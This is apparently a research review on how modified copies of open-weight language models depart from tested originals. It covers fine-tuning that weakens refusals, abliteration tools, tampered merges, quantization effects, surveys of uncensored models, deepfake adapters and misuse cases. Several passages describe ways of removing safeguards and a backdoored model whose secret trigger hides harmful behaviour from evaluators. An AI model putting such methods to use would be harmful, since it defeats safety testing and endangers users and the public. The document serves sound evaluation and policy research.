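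Wu and colleagues excluded models with fewer than two likes from these figures, which removed 93% of the 967,002 models that were otherwise old and large enough for the study. If the excluded models have even shorter cards, the gap across the whole site is wider. It is also unclear whether a good card attracts users or a popular model gives its maker more reason to write one.

A long model card may say nothing about safety. Wu and colleagues measured length, links and similar features, so a card with 400 words of installation instructions would count as well documented. Earlier studies looked more closely at content. Jones and colleagues, whom Wu and colleagues cite, rated cards for quality from 0 to 5 and found that the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than the 1,000 least-downloaded. Liang and colleagues' 2024 study of 32,111 cards found large differences in how fully uploaders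 completed the sections on intended use, evaluation and limitations.

Some harmful models have no description to check. Wang and colleagues examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that store files for CivArchive, many of which hold adapters for dozens or hundreds of models. Of these, 62% had no model card and 18% had an empty one. Only 12% had Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" label. A user who found a repository without the label would have little to report unless they downloaded the files and tried them.

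A detailed model card also doesn't prove that an upload is safe. The fake Privacy Filter had a thorough card because its makers had copied OpenAI's. By contrast, the GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face removed in October had its purpose in its name. If moderators mainly act on what uploaders write, the makers of harmful models have a reason to write as little as possible.

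## Controlled experiments: how far a modified copy departs from the tested original

Most derivatives are not tested, which matters less the more closely they resemble their parents. Researchers can measure this resemblance by giving both models the same questions. In these experiments, derivatives usually keep their parent's knowledge but not always its refusals. A capability evaluation of the parent is therefore a fairly good guide to most of its copies, but a safeguard evaluation is a poor one.

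### Harmless training data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. When the researchers deliberately tried to remove the safeguards, the share reached 80% for Llama and 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the share much less, but it did so in all five combinations of model and dataset they tested.

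Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated this kind of experiment many times to find out how reliable the results are. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two general-purpose datasets with no safety-related questions, and tested 150 checkpoints on 440 harmful requests. Every model trained on the datasets' original answers complied with harmful requests more often than before. The size of the increase depended partly on chance. Changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training, moved one Llama model's compliance rate from 73% to 82%.

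The Llama model lost much less safety when it trained on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar content or style causes most of the loss. However, the paper calls both parent models instruction-tuned but links to versions that Meta and Mistral released without that training. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, the models would have refused few requests even before the further training, and some of the rise in harmful answers may reflect a new ability to follow instructions.

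### Fine-tunes that strangers uploaded

Both teams made their own derivatives and chose the data and settings. People who upload models to a hub use all sorts of data, and some add safety examples. Laboratory experiments can show that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals, but not how often this happens on Hugging Face.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested fine-tunes that were already on the site. On five benchmarks of harmful requests, eight relatives of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B chat model gave harmful answers an average of 4.9 percentage points more often than the chat model. Four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B did 0.7 points better than their parent.

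The Llama figure probably overstates the loss. One of the eight is the pretrained model that Meta turned into the chat model, so it had no safety training to lose. It did 17.5 points worse than the chat model, the largest difference in the group. The other seven lost an average of 3.1 points, with a median of 2.0. Much of that loss comes from one model, Aegis-SFT-DPO, which lost 14.2 points. Its scores are fairly close to the pretrained model's on three of the four measures, so its maker may have started from that model too.

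Individual results varied widely. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative for programming, gave harmful answers 13.5 percentage points more often than its parent. Another Qwen derivative, which specialises in calling software tools, gave them 18.5 points less often but also refused far more harmless requests. The models' names were a poor guide to their safety. A Llama derivative labelled "abliterated" did only 1.9 points worse than the chat model, and a Qwen derivative called hh_harmful did 2.7 points worse than its parent.

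A laboratory experiment on the same Llama chat model produced much larger changes. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original model complied with 2% of questions about biological weapons. After it was fine-tuned on harmless data, it complied with 26% or 34%, depending on the dataset. After the researchers deliberately removed its safeguards, it complied with 58% or 67%, depending on the method. The two teams used different questions, which may explain some of the contrast, and eleven public derivatives is a small sample. Still, anyone who saw only the laboratory results would probably expect the typical public fine-tune to be much less safe than these eleven were.

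The public sample is biased towards well-documented derivatives. Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four models, favoured those with informative model cards, and then picked a varied set by hand. Uploaders who document their work well may also take more care over safety, so derivatives with no model card could be less safe than those tested.

### Merges and quantized copies

Ordinary merges seem to keep their parents' refusals fairly well. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that ten merges, one for each pair of five task-specific models, complied on average with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) also found that ordinary merges were about as safe as their parents, but that someone can tamper with two models so that each passes a safety test but their merge fails it.

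The effect of a merge depends on which models it combines. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) covers merges of a chat model with its pretrained version, which has less safety training. Merges containing more of the pretrained version did worse on a test of toxic language, but their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. *SafeMERGE* (2025), by contrast, describes a selective merging method that restored refusals lost during fine-tuning on mathematics and medical questions.

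Testing a modified copy doesn't always reveal tampering. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase. An evaluator who did not know the phrase would have found the model almost as safe as the original.

Quantized copies receive no new training data, but their safety behaviour can still differ from the original model's. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with copies that store each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognising harmful requests.

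Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction, on a different test. When the reply already began in a compliant way, the 4-bit copy gave harmful content 24.2% of the time and the original 18.0%. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly on either test.

The degree of compression did not predict these changes. Another format of similar size, Q4_K_M (used in GGUF files), affected neither Llama nor Qwen2.5. Kaya also cites an earlier audit in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some compressed copies, but by no more than 3 in any Q4_K_M copy. Two volunteers could therefore publish equally small copies of the same model that refuse different requests.

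An average over many models can hide such changes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), a group of small models refused 18.6% of harmless prompts at full precision and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Neither study found a significant change with 8-bit copies. This is mildly reassuring about CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, which used an 8-bit copy. However, GLM-5.2 is far larger than any model in the two studies, and CAISI's copy was in a different 8-bit format.

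### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

Differences of a few points between a parent model and a derivative are hard to measure reliably. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split each of five safety benchmarks into a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model and its instructions. They used every combination of prompt set and scorer to test 13 open models: four official chat models, three abliterated copies and six widely downloaded fine-tunes.

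Changing the scorer generally affected the results more than changing the prompts. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer marked 97% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, marked about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. If a derivative is reported as 12% unsafe and its parent as 97% unsafe, the gap may therefore come from different scorers rather than the models themselves.

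Some models kept roughly the same rank throughout. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the abliterated copies were always among the four least safe. The three models with the least stable ranks were all fine-tunes for particular fields. WiroAI-Finance's rank varied by nine positions, and the ranks of Llama-Finance-8B and the medical model Meditron3 varied by six. Nakao and Takemoto found that Meditron3 was worse than its parent at controlling a hospital robot, but this result may not hold on other tests.

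Models in the middle of a ranking can move both up and down and often have close rivals, so unstable ranks don't prove that their scores are unusually noisy. But most ordinary fine-tunes are probably in the middle. A tester could use almost any of these benchmarks to identify a model that has lost nearly all its refusals, but would need several to establish that a finance model is slightly less safe than its parent.

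### The safety gap

Refusals affect what a model will do for a malicious user, but the harm also depends on what the model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, built their Safety Gap Toolkit to measure both. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model fulfils. The safety gap is the effective dangerous capability of a copy without safeguards minus that of the original.

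Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests. Its effective dangerous capability, the product of the two, was about 0.03 (0.85 × 0.03). After the researchers removed its safeguards, accuracy was still 85% but compliance was 80%, so the product was 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80). The increase of about 0.65 came entirely from the change in compliance.

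The table shows this calculation for ten models, using the only method of removing safeguards that the researchers managed to apply to all of them. The gaps are calculated from unrounded products.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Effective dangerous capability, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
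| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.32, 0.74 | 0.41 |
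| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.16, 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.18, 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger, which is broadly right but has exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model because the original already complied with 18% of requests. The smallest Qwen models have almost no gap, or a negative one, because they complied with about three-quarters of requests before anyone altered them. A small gap can therefore mean that the original was already unsafe. A copy's effective capability after the safeguards are gone is a better measure of how dangerous it might be, and it rises more steadily with size.

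Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point in nine of the ten models. An institute that has measured the hazardous knowledge of the original Llama 3.1 405B has little need to repeat the test on an uncensored copy, and would only need to assume that the copy complies with most requests.

The formula is a rough estimate. A model that guessed the answers to WMDP's four-option questions and never refused a request would score 0.25, not far below the smallest Llama's 0.33. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model that does well on multiple-choice questions can give equally good practical instructions. Removing the safeguards this way damaged some models in ways that did not show up in their WMDP scores. For instance, the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions fell from 0.93 to 0.70. On the other hand, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), FAR.AI's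 own summary, acknowledges that the toolkit's small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

### OpenAI's worst-case copies of gpt-oss

Removing refusals leaves a model's knowledge roughly unchanged, but someone could also teach it new skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained copies of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

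The researchers compared these copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the tuned copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It generally beat the other open models, but often by a small margin. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models, and this conclusion contributed to its decision to release it.

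Testing only the released version of a model can be badly misleading. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned copy scored higher than human experts. Some of the improvement on the biology tests came from new skill, and some came from existing ability that the refusals had hidden.

For hacking, by contrast, extra training made little difference, and the original model never refused the tasks. On professional-level competition problems, the improvement was within the margin of error, and neither version could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Testing the original for hacking ability would therefore have given nearly the same result as testing the tuned copy.

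OpenAI did not tune the rival open models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. But it may also have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do, since Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small specialised datasets. They also had a commercial reason to hope for a reassuring result, although they published enough detail for outsiders to criticise the design.

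The hacking results are out of date as a guide to open models in general, because Kimi K3 has completed AISI's simulated corporate attack without extra training. OpenAI's method is more useful than its 2025 scores, and Anthropic seems to have used a similar one when it removed GLM-5.3's safeguards.

### Obscure models that beat popular ones

In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 derivatives of four popular models on 2,500 questions about mathematics, programming, general knowledge and reasoning. They found many obscure derivatives that were at least as strong as famous models, so testers looking for dangerous capabilities can't skip obscure derivatives on the assumption that they are weaker.

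The term "hidden gem" is used here for a model outside the most-downloaded 1% of its family tree that is in the top 1% for performance and beats every model in the most-downloaded group. There was at least one on every test in all four trees. On school mathematics, the best of the most popular Llama 3.1 8B models scored 83.2%, while a rarely downloaded fine-tune scored 96.0%. The gap was larger among Mistral 7B derivatives, where the best popular model scored 40.6% and a rarely downloaded one scored 80.7%.

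Luck can't explain differences this large, but it could explain some smaller ones, such as a 1.1-point gain on one Qwen test, because the best-scoring of several hundred models is likely to have also been lucky. Some makers may have trained their models on questions very similar to the test's, which would raise the score without making the model much better at mathematics in general.

Most derivatives were worse than the official versions. A randomly chosen model from the Llama tree answered about 60% of all questions correctly, compared with 71% for Meta's best version. But about 40 of the roughly 600 Llama models did better than Meta's best. More than 90% of the hidden gems had no documentation of the skill they excelled at, so an evaluator who relied on model cards would have missed nearly all of them.

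Even this study mostly looked at the better-known derivatives. For each tree, Kahana and colleagues took the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 random ones, did the same for adapters where enough existed, and dropped any that would not run. The least popular models on Hugging Face could include even better ones, or they could be mostly broken files.

The researchers did not test any dangerous capabilities. Their results make it more plausible that an obscure derivative could be unusually good at, for example, planning work with pathogens, but they don't show that such a model exists. A derivative that beats its small parent may still be much weaker than the best open model, which is larger. An attacker with enough hardware could use the larger model, so the obscure one would matter mainly to people who can only run small models.

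Finding such a derivative would not require fully evaluating every model. Kahana and colleagues also designed a search that gives all the candidates a few questions, quickly drops the weak ones and spends the remaining questions on the best. With an average of 50 questions per model, it typically found one of the top few models in each tree. At that rate, screening all 2,000 or so models would take about 100,000 answers, a tenth of the number Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed to study 192 models.

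## Surveys of models with safeguards removed: who makes, copies and uses them

Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models, but most have few users, and software developers build on only a handful of them. A safety institute that wanted to test only the uncensored models people use would therefore have far fewer to test. The evidence comes from three surveys of language models and one of image models. All four rely mainly on names, tags and descriptions, because running thousands of models would cost too much.

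### Three counts of uncensored models

The most recent survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers uploads to Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for 55 terms, some Chinese or Japanese, and went through all uploads by 15 prolific accounts. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 repositories it found, and GPT-5 rejected 30.3% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. "Original" here means the checkpoint whose maker removed the refusals, not the developer's official release.

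Keyword searches miss models whose makers don't describe them as uncensored. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find these through the models and data they were built from. For example, the description of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B doesn't mention safeguards, but it lists a training dataset known for harmful content. Lin and colleagues linked 17,104 models to their parent models and training data, labelled some from their descriptions, and trained a neural network to infer the labels of the others. The network classed 11,598 as uncensored.

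*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a simpler keyword search but also collected download counts and tested a sample of the models.

| Survey | Data up to | Method | Models | Compressed copies | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keywords, then GPT-5 | 12,182 | 67% | None given |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Links to parents and datasets | 11,598 | 75% | About 179 million |
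| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords | 8,608 | About half | 43.1 million |

The three surveys cover the same site and must overlap heavily, so adding the totals together would count many models two or three times.

The surveys' download figures differ largely because they define "uncensored" differently. Lin and colleagues include any model without safeguards, even if it never had any. The ten most downloaded models on their list account for nearly half of the 179 million downloads. Most of the ten are ordinary releases, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-Neo, whose developers did little or no safety training, and nobody removed refusals from them.

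Sokhansanj's figure of 43.1 million downloads is a better estimate for deliberately modified models, although the search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which probably brought in some models that still refuse harmful requests. The total is slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of one official model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Uncensored models therefore account for a small share of downloads from Hugging Face, but these figures exclude other hubs.

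Tests on small samples suggest that the labels are broadly right. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models they had classed as uncensored. These models answered 69% of the requests without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five official ones on 50 requests, and found that the modified models complied 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for the official ones. Size made no consistent difference, and some 14-billion-parameter models complied as often as much larger ones.

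It is less clear how many models the surveys miss or include by mistake. On 2,436 models with known labels, Lin and colleagues found that keyword matching was right 74% of the time, a language model that read the descriptions 85%, and their own method 99%. The last figure overstates how accurate the method would be on real uploads, which include many harder cases, because half of the test models came from established organisations that described their safety training and the other half had "uncensored" labels. All three methods also work less well when an uploader gives neither a description nor a parent model.

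These gaps matter less for public use than they might seem to, because people looking for an uncensored model search for the same words as the researchers. A model that isn't labelled with those words is hard for either group to find. The surveys are a much poorer guide to models that criminals share privately.

### Many makers, few copiers

Removing a model's refusals used to require some knowledge of its internal workings. Heretic, a free tool that appeared in late 2025, reduced the job to a single command. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original uncensored models per month before Heretic's release and 338 per month afterwards. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, from May 2026, reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, compared with about 600 in 2024.

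Heretic can't account for the whole increase. Makers used it for 54% of new originals in early 2026, so those using other or unnamed methods must have published roughly 155 a month, well above the earlier rate of 89.

10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that make uncensored models, and 61% of them had published just one. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies: mradermacher with 36%, Triangle104 with 11% and RichardErkhov with 4%. These accounts may not all be independent, since RichardErkhov claims to belong to "Team mradermacher".

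Mradermacher takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions about them, so its choices partly reflect what users want. RichardErkhov seems to convert almost anything, and only 6% of that account's output is uncensored. Most makers leave compression to others, and only 24% also publish compressed copies.

Originals have an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but the number varies widely. The account huihui-ai made 192 originals, from which other people made about 1,800 copies, or more than nine per original. Everyone else's originals average about 1.9 copies, and some presumably have none.

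As with official releases, the download counts of the originals don't include downloads of their copies. In Sokhansanj's data, mradermacher's repositories alone had 9.2 million downloads, 21.5% of the total.

Sokhansanj nevertheless concludes that people mostly download uncompressed versions, because quantized models had only 10.1% of downloads. This is hard to believe, since mradermacher alone had twice that share and mainly publishes compressed copies. Sokhansanj probably read the degree of compression from labels and treated models without a clear label as uncompressed. A repository that holds several compressed versions may not have a single degree of compression in its name, so it could easily be counted as uncompressed.

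Downloads are also concentrated among a few accounts. The top five had 60.6% of downloads and the top 20 had 85.8%. The abstract of Sokhansanj's paper mistakenly gives 60.6% as the share for the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, and 10a Labs repeats the error.

### What survives when an original disappears

10a Labs argues that removing an original uncensored model hardly affects its availability, because the copies are on other accounts. This is true of any model that someone else has already copied, since deleting a Hugging Face repository does not delete other users' copies.

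The survey's main example is less convincing. Triangle104's account and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs writes that the account's 936 compressed copies persist elsewhere, but those copies were on the account itself, so about 11% of all the compressed copies in the survey disappeared with it. Many of the same models may well have survived as copies by mradermacher or others, but 10a Labs doesn't count how many.

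Lin and colleagues offer better evidence that copies can survive a model's removal from Hugging Face. They searched five other hubs for the uncensored models they had found on Hugging Face, and 3,826 of them, or 33%, were on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope had 1,670, although Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. The descriptions on these hubs listed Hugging Face as the source. If Hugging Face deleted every uncensored model, a third of those Lin and colleagues identified would probably still be publicly available.

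10a Labs suggests that action against a few large copiers would reduce availability more than action against makers. It would certainly remove more files, but other volunteers could replace the lost copies as long as the originals remained, because making a compressed copy takes little skill and Hugging Face itself offers a tool for it. A hub would need to remove both the original and its copies to make a particular model hard to find, and it still could not remove copies from other hubs or private computers.

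The persistence of copies is less of a problem for testers than for moderators. The 12 compressed copies in Lin and colleagues' sample answered 68% of harmful requests, and the versions they were made from answered 72%. A tester who knows that the version a copy was made from no longer refuses such requests has little reason to run the same safeguard evaluation on the copy.

### Software uses what is easy to install

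10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, to find out which uncensored models people build on. Out of 44,705 candidate projects, it identified 1,643 applications that include an uncensored model, recommend one or use one by default. Of these applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing software.

Dolphin, a series of fine-tuned versions of models such as Llama and Mistral with the refusals removed, appears in 499 of these applications (30%). Ollama offers it in its registry, so a developer can install it with one command. The introductory files of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, and 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

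10a Labs concludes that use depends more on how easily developers can install a model than on how many models exist. Huihui-ai's models support this view, because they account for about 2,000 repositories, including copies, but appear in only 109 applications. Some of those applications are well known, though, and together the 109 have 4,264 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), over a third of the total for all 1,643 applications.

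The timing also suggests that the supply of models was not the main constraint. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic caused a surge in new models. 10a Labs credits improvements in Ollama, but coding assistants also made applications much easier to write during this period, so the evidence that Ollama caused the growth is weaker than the evidence that more models didn't.

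Lin and colleagues found a similar concentration among commercial websites, though around a different model. They examined settings pages, user discussions and network traffic to identify the sites' models, and confirmed that 52 sites used uncensored ones. Of those sites, 18 used MythoMax-L2-13b, a model made by a hobbyist. A version of MythoMax was among the 192 models that safety researchers Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested on eight benchmarks.

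Ease of installation probably matters less to a company that runs its own servers. In 85% of the cases Lin and colleagues examined, the site offered a service that the model's maker said the model was good at. For example, an erotic role-play site would choose a model described as suitable for erotic role-play.

One such site, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users and disguised its models by calling them "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Lin and colleagues learned from user discussions that these were compressed copies of two Dolphin models, which a third party had published on Hugging Face. The site's customers had no obvious way to tell this, and their use of the models would add little to download counts.

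Companies also pay for uncensored models. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. Volunteers then made 73 copies of it, and 77 GitHub projects use either this model or Venice's paid service. An uncensored model can therefore have a commercial sponsor, a public announcement and thousands of users without appearing in any government institute's report.

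The list of models to test is short. The Dolphin and huihui-ai families account for up to 37% of the applications that 10a Labs found, and MythoMax accounts for about a third of the websites that Lin and colleagues confirmed. These shares don't measure how many people use each model. Most of the GitHub projects are obscure, with an average of seven stars each, and NPR points out that nobody can easily observe what people do with a model on their own computer.

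### How many of the applications are malicious?

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers software for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and software for producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The last category is broad enough to include a lot of software unrelated to crime.

Judging by the totals, the label probably does reach that far. The survey includes 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 applications for sexual role-play or storytelling. Even if all 358 were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must be something else, such as general chatbots.

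10a Labs classed the other 1,232 applications as ambiguous and none as harmless. A program that used Dolphin to summarise documents on someone's laptop would therefore count as ambiguous. Its developer may have wanted a model that doesn't refuse to summarise a crime novel, or may just have picked one from Ollama's list.

Lin and colleagues got a much lower figure. Two security professionals reviewed GitHub projects by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged only 14 of these (6%) malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling, and most of the others harmless. Their search was smaller and earlier, and malicious projects could have become more common since, but part of the gap probably comes from the definition and from using a machine to apply it.

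10a Labs acknowledges that nobody checked the classifier's labels against human judgements. Errors could affect the number of applications as well as the malicious share, because the classifier accepted only 1,643 of the 44,705 GitHub projects. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the roughly 43,000 irrelevant projects, about 430 of the 1,643 would be mistakes.

Some malicious applications are easy to recognise by name. One GitHub user published two tools with names that refer to hacking and malware generation, both built on Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. 10a Labs points out that such tools use an ordinary uncensored model and get their purpose from the instructions and interface around it. Testing the model alone would not reveal that a hacking tool uses it, but searching GitHub would. Neither method shows whether anyone has used the tool to commit a crime.

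### Do popular models attract more safeguard removal?

Makers of uncensored models mostly start from families that are already popular. In 10a Labs' data, Llama and Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the repositories, while Google's Gemma and Mistral's models have much smaller shares.

Changes over time fit the same explanation. In early 2024, 1% of new uncensored repositories were based on Chinese models. That share reached 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Qwen accounts for most of the increase. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide use rather than a preference for Chinese models, because some of the most active makers still work mainly with Western ones.

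Fame alone doesn't seem to lead people to make many uncensored versions of a model. DeepSeek and GLM get far more publicity than a typical small Qwen model, yet Sokhansanj found only modest numbers of uncensored versions of either. Many of their best-known models are too large for hobbyists to run. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer.

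The decline of Microsoft's Phi is harder to explain. Its share of uncensored models fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but hobbyists could also have lost interest in it.

None of the surveys can show that people remove safeguards from popular models more often than popularity alone would predict. Qwen comes in many sizes and has very many derivatives of every kind, so it would have many uncensored versions even if makers chose derivatives at random. A proper comparison would divide the number of uncensored models in each family by the family's total number of derivatives. Popularity may also become less important as removing safeguards gets easier. One maker used Heretic to uncensor models from 72 families in 79 days.

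Testers who concentrate on popular families will at least have examined the models that most uncensored versions are made from. Capability evaluations of those original models are useful for judging the uncensored versions too, because removing refusals usually leaves a model's knowledge intact. But government institutes mostly test the largest new releases, while hobbyists mostly modify small models. Academic benchmarks are often run on small Llama and Qwen models, so they are probably a better guide to what the typical uncensored model knows.

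### Image models made to depict one person

Unlike harmful derivatives of chatbots, most harmful derivatives of image models add something to the parent model instead of removing its refusals. A maker trains an adapter on photographs of a particular person so the image generator can produce new pictures of that person. This can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

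*Deepfakes on Demand* counts almost 35,000 deepfake models on Civitai up to December 2024, based on the tag "Celebrity". At least 80% of the models with this tag were adapters. Half of the 2,804 people who uploaded them uploaded only one, while one user uploaded 975. This resembles the pattern for uncensored chatbots, where many people make one model and a few make hundreds.

Downloads are spread much more evenly, however. The 100 most popular of these models had 1.43 million of the 14.9 million downloads, less than 10%, and the average model had about 430. One Dolphin model can serve thousands of purposes, but an adapter trained on one actress is of no use to someone who wants pictures of another person.

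A low download count is a poor reason to ignore a deepfake model. One of the adapters depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and it could do that person serious harm even if only one user downloaded it. Of the 100 most popular models, 97 depicted women.

The count leaves out any model that its maker did not tag "Celebrity". Tags are also a poor measure of sexual use. Only 0.2% of the models were tagged "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people at the time, which gave makers a reason to avoid the tag.

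Uploads jumped in August 2024, apparently because a new parent model, the image generator Flux, came out that month. In a separate sample that excluded rarely used models, 29% of Flux derivatives depicted real people, compared with 7% of derivatives of the older Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion had more downloads, so popularity can't explain the difference. Flux produced better pictures and was easier to adapt, which probably mattered more.

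Testing tens of thousands of adapters would achieve little, because an adapter's name usually identifies the person it depicts, and a moderator can act on that. Testing a few popular image-editing tools, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did, may now be more useful, because these tools need only a photograph of the victim and no adapter.

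## Misuse reports and internet scans: which models turn up in practice

Surveys can count uncensored models and the software built on them, but not the crimes people commit with them. Cases in which investigators identified the model an attacker used are better evidence. In the 2025 and 2026 cases involving text or code, the model was usually a closed service such as Gemini or Claude, and most of the others were well-known open models. Obscure checkpoints rarely appear, but this is only weak evidence that criminals avoid them, because companies can see misuse of their own services much more easily than misuse of a model on someone's private computer. Image abuse is different because people often make a small custom model specifically for it.

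### Cases in which investigators identified the model

Many of the cases come from the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a report that Google Threat Intelligence Group regularly publishes on how attackers use AI. The 2025 edition covers malware that sends requests to an AI model while it runs. The February 2026 edition adds a criminal chatbot service, and the May 2026 edition adds malware for Android phones.

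Security companies have investigated others. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, identified the models behind two criminal chatbots, and Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a hacking campaign that came to light in November 2026. Infosecurity Magazine summarised Anthropic's account of how criminals had used Claude. The table also includes PromptLock, a false alarm. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that the supposed ransomware was a research prototype.

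| Case | Model | Group | Source | How firm the identification is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE malware | Gemini | Closed service | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Firm, from the malware's code |
| PROMPTSPY malware | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Closed service | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Firm, from the malware's code |
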